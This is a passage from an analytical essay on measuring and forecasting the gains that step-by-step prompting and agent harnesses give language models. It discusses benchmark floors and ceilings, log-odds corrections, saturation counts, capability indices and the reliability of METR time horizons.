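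The instruction also slows replies. The models without built-in reasoning took 35% to 600% longer to answer step by step than directly, which added about 5 to 15 seconds. The reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer. Because their replies were slower to begin with, this added 10 to 20 seconds, a delay that a gain of 3 points will seldom justify.

The relative value of different prompts has also changed. In 2022, worked examples beat the bare instruction on GSM8K by 8 points in text-davinci-002. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite order in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Mistral trained one of them, Mathstral, specifically for mathematics, and the other two are general-purpose.

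| Model | Problem alone (%) | Bare instruction (%) | Eight GSM8K examples (%) | Eight of the model's own solutions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 73.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 86.4 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 82.0 |

The examples in the fourth column came from the GSM8K training set, with solutions written by people. Mathstral and Qwen scored lower with these examples than with no prompt at all. Pushkin and colleagues think that such examples distract a model that already reasons well, because it has to copy an unfamiliar style and format while it solves the problem. The results in the last column support this explanation. When the examples were solutions the model had written itself after the bare instruction, the drop disappeared for Qwen and nearly disappeared for Mathstral.

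Llama is the exception in the second column because it sometimes answered before it reasoned. One problem asks how much water is in a mixture of 15 liters of pineapple drink and 10 liters of orange drink, less one liter of the orange drink that was spilled. Llama began with "16 liters", reached the correct 15 partway through its explanation, and then reasoned its way back to 16. Mathstral worked through the same quantities first and answered 15. The instruction still adds 14 points to Llama's score, and this seems to be mostly because it puts the reasoning before the answer.

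The scoring method nearly led to the false conclusion that more examples greatly improved Qwen's reasoning. When a program searched the replies for the answer marker used in GSM8K, Qwen scored 3.0% with one example and 81.1% with sixteen. The one-example score was so low because 96.5% of those replies had no readable answer in the expected place. When a follow-up question asked the model for its final number, the same solutions scored 86.9% with one example and 84.5% with sixteen.

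The evidence for a trend is weak because the three models are close in size and all date from 2024. Pushkin and colleagues expect unprompted replies to eventually beat "Let's think step by step", but in their results the phrase still added 2.3 points to the scores of both stronger models, or about 30 questions out of 1,319. The two studies do show that the instruction adds little to models that already reason without being asked. As more models do so, its average effect should shrink toward zero, regardless of how much the reasoning itself helps.

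### Which tasks gain

The largest survey of the subject is *To CoT or not to CoT?* by Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024). They reviewed all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared step-by-step prompting with direct answers, in 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points on tasks of symbol manipulation, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across these three groups, step-by-step prompting raised accuracy from 45.5% to 56.9%, compared with a rise from 56.1% to 56.8% on all other tasks.

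Sprague and colleagues don't count that last 0.7 points as a success, because the step-by-step replies used more computation. A fairer comparison would use the same amount of computation for direct answers, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

They then ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. They checked that the direct answers came early in the reply, a step many studies omit. Step-by-step prompting raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but scored about the same as direct prompting on questions of common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. One question without a gain was where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. Finding the answer (a waterfall) takes the right association rather than a chain of deductions.

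The dividing line, on their account, is whether a problem translates naturally into a formal system such as arithmetic or first-order logic. Up to 95% of the gain on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply. Several apparent exceptions in the survey turned out to involve formal reasoning. MMLU's moral scenarios questions, for example, require two independent judgments, which the model must combine into one answer option.

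The experiment separated planning from execution to find out what the written steps contribute. The model first turned the problem into a formal plan, and then either answered directly, worked through the plan in writing, or passed it to a symbolic solver (a program that executes the plan exactly). Working in writing gave better results than answering directly, and the solver did better still. Most of the gain therefore comes from carrying out operations accurately, which fits the evidence that errors compound when each step depends on earlier ones.

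The gain measured on a mixed benchmark therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. If 30% of the questions are mathematical and gain 20 points each, and the others gain nothing, the benchmark shows a gain of 6 points. The moderate gains on GPQA Diamond may partly reflect such a mixture, since physics and chemistry questions often require a calculation and many biology questions don't. Forecasters should treat the mathematical questions as a separate benchmark.

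Written reasoning lowers accuracy on some tasks, and this can happen with more capable models too. *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, by Liu and colleagues, examines tasks on which deliberating makes people perform worse. One is the artificial-grammar task on which strong models lost more than Llama 3.1 8B. The model sees strings of letters that follow hidden rules and has to say whether new strings follow them too. One possible explanation for the larger losses is that strong models score higher when they answer directly. If reasoning aloud brought every model down to about 60%, by leading it to a simple but wrong rule, a model that scores 90% directly would lose 30 points and one that scores 65% would lose 5. On a task like this the gain becomes more negative with capability, whereas a curve fitted to mathematics benchmarks would predict the opposite.

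### What models can do without written reasoning

A model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, puts very different kinds of questions on a common scale. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes on mathematics when it answered without written reasoning.

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, extended this work to 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and 43 benchmarks of mathematics, programming, knowledge, tool use and safety-related judgments. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop the models from writing anything before the answer. For each model they then fitted a curve of the form

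log-odds of success = k × (ln h − ln t),

where t is the time a person takes, k is the steepness and h is the horizon.

They needed to know how long a person would take to answer each question. Some benchmarks came with measured times. For others they ran small trials with people, and for the rest Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the time after seeing examples of known times. In these estimates, people may use a calculator, pencil and paper, but no language model.

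GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes, and horizons had doubled every 373 days on average (95% interval 167 to 691). The 3-minute figure isn't comparable to Greenblatt's 3.5 minutes for an older model, because the questions and prompts differ.

If Claude's time estimates are all too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, but the doubling time doesn't change. The estimates distort the trend only if that factor changes with the length of the task. For instance, if the true times grew as the estimates to the power 1.2, the horizon would really double every 373 / 1.2, or 311 days. On the questions with measured human times alone, the doubling time was 349 days, close to the main result, but the interval of 166 to 1,883 days is too wide to determine the doubling time precisely.

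Ward and colleagues have a second scale, based on reasoning tokens instead of human times. They had OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, try each question eight times and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it needed for a right answer. On this scale, GPT-5.5 reaches 50% at about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time is 437 days (341 to 571). The scale has to leave out questions that o3-mini never solved, though other models rarely solved those without reasoning.

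Some of the measured ability is surely recall, since a few benchmarks ask for facts. But models trained to reason first may do badly when forced into a short answer, which would make the true horizon longer than measured. The main trend is also based mostly on short tasks. Very few take people over half an hour, so the projection to about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030 moves toward lengths where the data are sparse.

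This trend looks gradual, with no sign of a threshold. If the horizon doubles about once a year and k stays the same, the log-odds of success on any fixed task rise by k × ln 2 each year. With k = 0.5, a success rate of 50% this year would rise to 59% next year and 67% the year after.

The main round of training on text drives part of the rise. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), found that models reason better without written steps when the base model (the model before any further training) has lower perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the training loss, so the threshold loss of 2.2 in the experiments by Du and colleagues corresponds to a perplexity of about 9. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence that perplexity and reasoning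 without written steps are strongly correlated across models.

This kind of correlation is confounded, because newer models tend to have better data and more of every other kind of training as well as lower perplexity. But a developer knows the base model's perplexity before any later training, so it can still serve as an early sign of how good the direct answers will be. It is a weaker guide to the step-by-step answers, which also depend on how the developer later trains the model to reason.

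Wang, Low and colleagues found that some architectural changes also improve reasoning without written steps. According to draganover, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers several times. That would let the model do more dependent operations before it writes a token. A trend fitted to models with a fixed number of passes could then underestimate how fast reasoning without written steps improves.

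### What built-in reasoning adds

The natural way to measure the value of built-in reasoning is to switch it on and off in one model, but with it off, the model often still writes some reasoning in its reply. The filler-token tests of Claude Opus 4.5 avoided this problem by requiring the model to answer immediately in the comparison condition. In those tests, reasoning added 45 points.

Factual questions should lie at the other extreme. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,400 questions that a model can answer only from stored knowledge, such as what year an obscure museum opened. Li removed questions that could be answered with a rule or arithmetic. Reasoning might help a model recall a fact through related ones, or narrow a founding date to a plausible century, but it can't supply a year that the model never learned.

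Across 93 open-weight models, the score rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91% of the variation (R² = 0.91). Once size was taken into account, scores rose by only about 0.13 points per month of release date, which is indistinguishable from zero. Li calculates that this rise would have been ten times as large if factual knowledge had become more compact as quickly as other abilities have. Built-in reasoning spread widely among new models in that period, so it evidently did little for factual recall. This evidence is indirect, since much else changed between the models, but it agrees with the small gains that Sprague and colleagues found on knowledge questions.

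The value of written reasoning appears to be growing for longer tasks. Ward and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubles every 373 days without written reasoning, and they compare this with the 182 days METR measured on software tasks for models that could reason in writing. At those rates, the horizon grows about twofold a year without reasoning and fourfold with it, so the ratio between them doubles about every year. Ward and colleagues think the two trends split after GPT-4, when most progress, on their reading, came from written reasoning. The ratio is only a rough guide because the two trends come from different tasks and the software agents could also use tools.

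The ratio can grow without the gain in points growing on every benchmark. When k = 1, accuracy on the curve above is h / (h + t). Suppose a model has a horizon of 3 minutes without reasoning and 2 hours with it, and its successor a year later has horizons of 6 minutes and 8 hours.

| Task length | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) | Gain (points) | Gain a year later (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
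| 1 minute | 75.0 | 99.2 | 24.2 | 14.1 |
| 20 minutes | 13.0 | 85.7 | 72.7 | 72.9 |
| 10 hours | 0.5 | 16.7 | 16.2 | 43.5 |

In this example, the gain for the same pair of models falls on short tasks, stays level on medium ones and almost triples on long ones. It is largest on tasks whose length falls between the two horizons. An evaluator who tested only one-minute questions would see the gain from reasoning shrink and miss that reasoning had begun to make ten-hour tasks possible.

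The Mistral results fit this pattern, since the small model gained more than the large one on GSM8K, a benchmark of short problems. To learn whether written reasoning is becoming more or less valuable, the evaluator has to group the questions by length or number of steps and look at each group separately.

### A method that helped mid-level models most

Step-by-step prompting is one of many aids that developers add to a model. A model that works on long tasks, usually called an agent, runs inside software that supplies its instructions, tools, stored notes and written procedures. Evidence on this software is relevant to the forecasting problem because it shows how another method's value can change with the model's capability.

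In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a second model revise the agent's software after each batch of tasks. The second model read the records of the agent's attempts and rewrote the procedures (on one benchmark also the prompts and notes), and the agent used the new version on the next batch. The gain is the change in the share of tasks solved, compared with the original software. The three benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, where the agent repairs faults in real software projects; MCP-Atlas, where it uses outside tools; and SkillsBench, where it follows written procedures in many fields.

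| Model | SWE-bench gain (points) | MCP-Atlas gain (points) | SkillsBench gain (points) | SWE-bench before (%) | MCP-Atlas before (%) | SkillsBench before (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.3 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 20.7 | 25.0 | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 26.2 | 28.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 15.1 | 66.0 | 42.4 | 5.8 |
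| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 73.2 | 54.0 | 24.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 74.2 | 61.0 | 25.6 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the weakest model gained 4 points, the next two gained 16 to 19, and the three strongest gained under 3. On MCP-Atlas, gains peaked in the same range of model strength, but the peak was lower. On SkillsBench, gains varied irregularly across models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest.

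The small gains in the table may be partly an artifact of selection. For each model, Lin and colleagues had three models write the updates and reported the best result. If each gain carried an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, picking the best of three would add about 1.7 points on average even if the updates were useless. That could account for much of a 2.6-point gain, but not of a 19-point one.

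The weakest model, Qwen3-32B, seems to have gained so little, despite having the most room to improve, because it rarely opened the relevant procedures and followed them poorly when it did. On SkillsBench, it opened a relevant procedure in only 25% of its attempts, against 96% for Claude Opus 4.6. When it did open one, a judge model found that it followed the guidance 14% of the time, against 76% for Opus. Its adherence score also fell during a task, from 0.52 just after opening the procedure to 0.13 at the end, while Opus's fell from 0.89 to 0.80. In one case Qwen3-32B treated a procedure as a finished script and, when that failed, gave up without trying the alternatives the procedure listed.

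The obstacle was the weak agents' inability to use the written procedures, rather than the quality of the procedures. Updates from a model with 9 billion parameters helped about as much as updates from Opus. The small models of 2022 had a similar problem, often failing to finish a chain of reasoning that a prompt had started. Forecasters can count such failures before any gain appears, and a rising share of procedures opened and followed could indicate that the method is about to start working.

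Lin and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have little room to improve because they already solve most tasks. This is reasonable for SWE-bench Verified but hard to apply to SkillsBench, where Opus initially solved about a quarter of the tasks and still gained only 5.8 points. Perhaps a strong model has already learned much of what the new procedures contain.

Other comparisons show the same decline between some models and an increase between others. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares OpenCode, a full-featured coding agent, with the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the later Qwen3.7-Max. With DeepSeek models, the lead was small for R1, larger for V3 and V3.1, and almost gone for V4-Pro (34.3% against 33.7%).

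The strongest models can gain the most from agent software on harder tasks. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites an experiment by Starace that tested five models with three kinds of agent software on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. The most capable model gained the most at the harder level of the benchmark, although Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the software. The paper also cites a comparison of ten models by Hu and colleagues, in which gains shrank with capability on fixing software bugs but grew on open-ended programming projects.

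Whether a model counts as mid-level therefore seems to depend on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already strong on SWE-bench Verified, where it gained 2.4 points, but still weak on SkillsBench, where it gained 15.1. A method whose gains have peaked on one benchmark may only be starting to help on a harder one, so evaluators should test it at several levels of difficulty before predicting that the next model won't need it.

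## Correcting scores for benchmark floors and ceilings

Log-odds help to show whether a method has stopped helping a strong model or the benchmark has too little room left to show a gain. If a model's odds of a right answer quadruple with each generation, its log-odds rise by the same amount each time, even though its accuracy gains fewer points as it nears 100%.

| Generation | Odds of a right answer | Log-odds | Score (%) | Rise in score (points) |
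| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50.0 | |
| 2 | 4 | 1.39 | 80.0 | 30 |
| 3 | 16 | 2.77 | 94.1 | 14 |
| 4 | 64 | 4.16 | 98.5 | 4 |

As scores approach 100%, equal increases in log-odds produce smaller increases in score, so progress appears to slow even when the log-odds rise steadily. Gains from a method shrink in the same way. If step-by-step prompting takes a model from 90% to 95%, it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.1. The same change in odds would take a model from 20% to about 35%, so a 5-point gain in one model can be equivalent to a 15-point gain in another.

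In Wei and colleagues' 2022 results, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% on the one-step SingleOp problems both with and without written steps. It could not have gained more than 5.9 points, and halving its errors would have added only 3. On the longer MultiArith problems, the same model gained 52.5 points. The zero gain on SingleOp is therefore weak evidence about step-by-step prompting in general. The smaller PaLM 62B provides better evidence about one-step problems, because it could have gained up to 12 points on SingleOp but lost 2.3. Written steps probably do little for problems that have only one step.

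A model's scores are more likely to follow a straight trend in log-odds than in percentage points, though this isn't guaranteed.

### From a raw score to corrected log-odds

The corrections have an order, because log-odds only make sense for a score that can run from 0 to 1. An evaluator starts by rescaling for guessing and faulty questions:

p = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The formula assumes that a model can correctly answer a share p of the questions and guesses on the rest. It scores at the floor on the questions it guesses and at the ceiling on the others. The ceiling is below 100% because some answer keys are wrong. The overall score is then p × ceiling + (1 − p) × floor, and solving for p gives the formula. Real models can often rule out an option or two before they guess, so p is only a rough estimate of the share they can answer.

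Rescaling also enlarges gains. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, the range is 70 points, so a raw gain of 7 points becomes 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. An evaluator comparing this gain with one on GSM8K, where the floor is close to zero, should rescale both.

The next step is to take log-odds, which simplify to

log-odds = ln( (score − floor) / (ceiling − score) ).

Sampling error comes last. A score s on n questions has a standard error of about √( s(1 − s)/n ). For a score of 90% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, that is 2.1 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 86% to 94%. To convert the standard error to log-odds, the evaluator multiplies it by

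(ceiling − floor) / ( (score − floor) × (ceiling − score) ),

with all scores written as shares. If the floor is 25% and the ceiling 98%, a score of 90% has log-odds of ln(65/8), or 2.10, with a standard error of 0.30.

Small gains near the ceiling are hard to confirm. On 198 questions, the difference between 90% and 95% is about 1.9 standard errors if the scores come from two separate groups of questions, just short of significance at the usual 95% level. The matching difference between 20% and 35% is more than three standard errors. Testing both prompts on the same questions usually reduces the error, but adding questions is the most reliable way to reduce it. Reducing the standard error at 90% to half a percentage point takes 3,600 questions.

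When a score is at or beyond the assumed floor or ceiling, the log-odds are infinite or undefined. Dropping models with such scores would bias the trend, because only the best and worst models have them. It is better to include the floor and ceiling in the curve and fit it to the counts of right and wrong answers, which are usable at any score.

### What a wrong ceiling does

The ceiling matters most when scores are close to it, because the log-odds then depend on the small difference between score and ceiling. For example, if a benchmark has a floor of zero and a true ceiling of 94%, and the odds after rescaling quadruple from each model in a series to the next, the true step in log-odds is always 1.39.

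| Change in raw score (%) | Step if the assumed ceiling is 94% | Step if it is 100% | Step if it is 93% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 47.0 to 75.2 | 1.39 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| 75.2 to 88.5 | 1.39 | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| 88.5 to 92.6 | 1.39 | 0.48 | 2.36 |

Ignoring the faulty questions makes progress appear to fall by more than half, while setting the ceiling one point too low makes it appear to accelerate.

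The same problem affects the finding that Mistral's small model gained more on GSM8K than its large one. Step-by-step prompting raised Ministral 3 8B's score from 23.9% to 93.2% and Mistral Large 3's from 55.5% to 96.4%. With a floor of zero, their gains in log-odds depend on the ceiling as follows.

| Assumed ceiling (%) | Gain of Ministral 3 8B | Gain of Mistral Large 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.78 | 3.07 |
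| 98 | 4.10 | 3.83 |
| 97 | 4.32 | 4.79 |

If the ceiling is 100%, the larger model clearly gains less. At 98% the two gains are too close to tell apart, and at 97% the larger model seems to gain more, although that difference is well within sampling error. Cobbe and colleagues' estimate of faulty problems suggests a ceiling above 98%, but they were not trying to distinguish between ceilings this close together. GSM8K therefore can't show whether written reasoning helps the larger Mistral model less than the smaller one.

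One way to find a benchmark's ceiling is to fit a curve to the best scores over time and see where it levels off. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. For each of five benchmarks, he fitted a straight line and two kinds of S-shaped curve to the highest score reached by each date. He then chose among the three using a measure that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters.

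| Benchmark | Record scores used | Best-fitting curve | Fitted ceiling (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 7 | logistic | 94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | logistic | 92 |
| HumanEval | 10 | Gompertz | 104 |
| GSM8K | 10 | straight line | none |
| MATH | 9 | straight line | none |

The 104% ceiling for HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, is impossible. The 92% ceiling for GPQA Diamond is also wrong, since the best models now score above 96%. Using 92% in the rescaling formula would leave those models without valid log-odds. For MMLU, the straight line fitted almost as well as the S-curve, so those seven data points are weak evidence for any ceiling.

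A more basic problem with the method than small samples is that a curve over time levels off whenever developers make less progress, even if faulty questions aren't the cause. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting an S-curve to its time horizons. When the data come only from the rising part of the curve, small differences can produce very different ceilings.

Checking the questions gives a more reliable estimate of the ceiling. Experts can review a random sample, or only the questions where several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the key. The second approach finds faults faster but misses questions where the models make the same mistake as the key, so it shouldn't be the only source for the estimate. If 6 out of 150 randomly chosen questions are faulty, the ceiling is about 96%, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. An evaluator should then repeat the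 analysis with ceilings across the range implied by that error and report any conclusion that changes.

### Scores near the floor

A raw score hides progress near the floor in the same way. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 (*Remote Labor Index*), the best agent scored 2.5%. In its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

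The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% multiplies the odds of success by 27, an increase of 3.3 in log-odds. Another increase of that size would take the score to about 95%. In percentage points, the step from 2.5% to 21% is slightly smaller than the step from 21% to 41.3%, but in log-odds it is more than twice as large (2.3 against 1.0). Much of the improvement therefore came while the scores still looked low.

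Log-odds are also less certain at this end. On a test of 200 projects, 2.5% would be five successes. The odds would have grown 46-fold if there had been three successes, and 19-fold if there had been seven. The improvement is clear in both cases, but the slope of a trend that starts from so few successes is uncertain.

A model can't complete a freelance project by guessing, so the floor is zero. On multiple-choice tests, a small error in the floor distorts the corrected score of a model just above the guessing rate, much as a small error in the ceiling does for a model just below the ceiling. A score of 27% gives p = 2.7% with a floor of 25%, and p = 3.9% with a floor of 24%. The floor can easily be that much lower for models that lose points for badly formatted answers.

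### How many benchmarks are saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives the most systematic count, covering 60 text benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the benchmark allows, and stagnated when those scores are indistinguishable but well below that limit. The distinction matters for threshold effects because a new method can separate models again on a stagnated benchmark. The paper gives reasoning models and models with tools as examples.

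They measure saturation by comparing the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

index = exp( −( (s₁ − s₅) / SE )² ),

where SE is the standard error of the difference. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls toward 0 as they move apart. For 29 of the 60 benchmarks it was 0.7 or higher, and for 14 of those it was at least 0.9.

That "nearly half" depends on an unusual standard error, in which Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate. If the best model scores 96% and the fifth best 92% on 198 questions, the index is 0.82, which counts as high saturation. With the ordinary standard error, it would be 0.06, which counts as low. The ranking of benchmarks is more trustworthy than the count, because when they tried the ordinary standard error on their data, the order stayed much the same but only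 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation classes.

The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which five models all score 30% would count as highly saturated. They acknowledge this and say that good estimates of real ceilings are rarely available.

Benchmark age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the last two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though the trend was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this partly follows from the formula. On 10,000 questions, the same scores of 96% and 92% give an index of 0.24.

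Keeping test questions private did not seem to prevent saturation, since public and private benchmarks were about equally saturated. Akhtar and colleagues advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so even a fairly strong protective effect could have gone unnoticed. Benchmarks with open-ended answers saturated about as much as those with fixed options, with around 30 in each group. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. BIG-Bench Hard was among the benchmarks still unsaturated.

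Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented faults, such as wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions or overlap with training data. Wrong answer keys lower the ceiling, but a model that has seen the questions can score well above its real ability, possibly without written reasoning. Leaked questions can therefore raise direct-answer scores and shrink the gain from step-by-step prompting, even when scores are far below the ceiling.

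### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Since no single benchmark stays useful for long, a trend over several years has to join results from many. Item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams, offers a way to do this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies it to language models, and Epoch AI uses the approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

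expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. In log-odds, the formula is just α(C − D).

Scores from models tested on two benchmarks can put both benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easy one, model B scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one, and model C scores 50% on the hard one. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0 and a score of 88% has log-odds of about 2, so B is about 2/0.1 = 20 points above A. By the same calculation, C is about 20 points above B, and so about 40 above A. Neither benchmark alone could show this gap clearly, because A would score about 2% on the hard one and C would score about 98% on the easy one.

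A benchmark's slope determines how wide a range of models it can separate. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. A steep benchmark distinguishes well between models near its difficulty but quickly stops being useful outside that range.

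Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, without assuming how capability depends on compute or release date. It includes a model only if at least four of its normalized scores lie between 10% and 90%. It also uses that model's more extreme scores, but raises any below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowers any above 99.9% to 99.9%. The curve rises to 100%, so if faulty questions limit scores on a benchmark to 94% and the normalization doesn't allow for this, the missing points show up in the fit as a shallower slope, extra noise or lower capability in the best models.

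The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other value is relative to those two. The scale has no maximum. In principle, a rise from 100 to 110 is as large an improvement as one from 140 to 150, but a single model's score is meaningful only in comparison with others. A 10-point rise multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

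Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra later roughly tied the new one. Epoch AI estimated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, time horizons would double about every four months if 5 points still meant one doubling.

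Under this formula, the older benchmarks now do little to distinguish between strong models. A model at 169 should score about 99.3% on ARC-AGI and a model at 174 about 99.8%, only half a point more. WeirdML has a shallower slope, so the expected scores are about 87% and 91%. That gap is large enough to detect the 5-point difference between the models, but only if the benchmark has enough questions.

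Using a single scale means assuming that models which improve at one thing improve at everything. Krakauer tested this assumption on 19 models with scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond, and found that one common factor accounted for 90% of the variation. Part of that is because scores on all five benchmarks rose over time. When he analyzed separate periods using four benchmarks, the common factor's share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models appeared in late 2024.

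He interprets the fall as growing specialization, which is plausible, but the last period has only four models. Saturation could also cause the fall, because when nearly all models score around 95% on GSM8K, the remaining differences are mostly noise and correlate with nothing. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, which are useful when the method under study helps in only one of these fields. Step-by-step prompting helps mainly with mathematics and logic, so the mathematics index may predict its gain better than the general index.

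### Why time horizons are becoming hard to measure

The time horizon also has a ceiling in practice, set by the longest tasks in METR's suite. To estimate a model's horizon, METR fits the same curve that Ward and colleagues later used. With a 50% horizon of h and a steepness of β, the length at which the model succeeds with probability p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The horizon for 80% success is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the horizon for 50% success. This is a quarter of h when β = 1 and about a tenth of h when β = 0.6.

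Occasional failures on easy tasks can raise a model's estimated 50% time horizon. The fitted curve predicts almost certain success on tasks of a few seconds, so a few failures there flatten it, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task. METR (2026) demonstrated this in March by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although the edited results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

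The ceiling is wrong here too, because the curve allows for 100% success where the model reaches slightly less. One of METR's alternative fits sets the ceiling at 99.5% and implies a 50% horizon of about 11 hours for Opus 4.6, so that correction alone does not remove the distortion. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Curves that gave every model the same steepness best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

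The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. The suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 groups of similar tasks, and none took a person over 30 hours. Leaving out the public tasks cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to about 7 hours, mainly because the model did very well on a few research tasks. Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that only 19 tasks took people more than 8 hours by METR's estimates. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95% interval for its 50% horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

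The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are therefore likely to be overestimated, which probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

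The trend seems more reliable than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The analysis could not rule out an error that grows with task length, which would change the doubling time. Such an error could arise, for example, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people.

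Even an exact human completion time is an imperfect measure of a task's difficulty for a model. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and outside that range it rises almost steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress would look unusually fast while the best models were passing through the 2-to-30-minute range.

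Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that the concept of a horizon holds for very long tasks. People can rarely split an hour of debugging among several workers, but they nearly always divide a project of several years into parts. If most long projects are really collections of shorter tasks, a model that can do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, and a longer horizon would mean little. She expects this won't fully work, since dividing up a project well is itself a long task. A colleague suggested instead measuring how long a large team would need.

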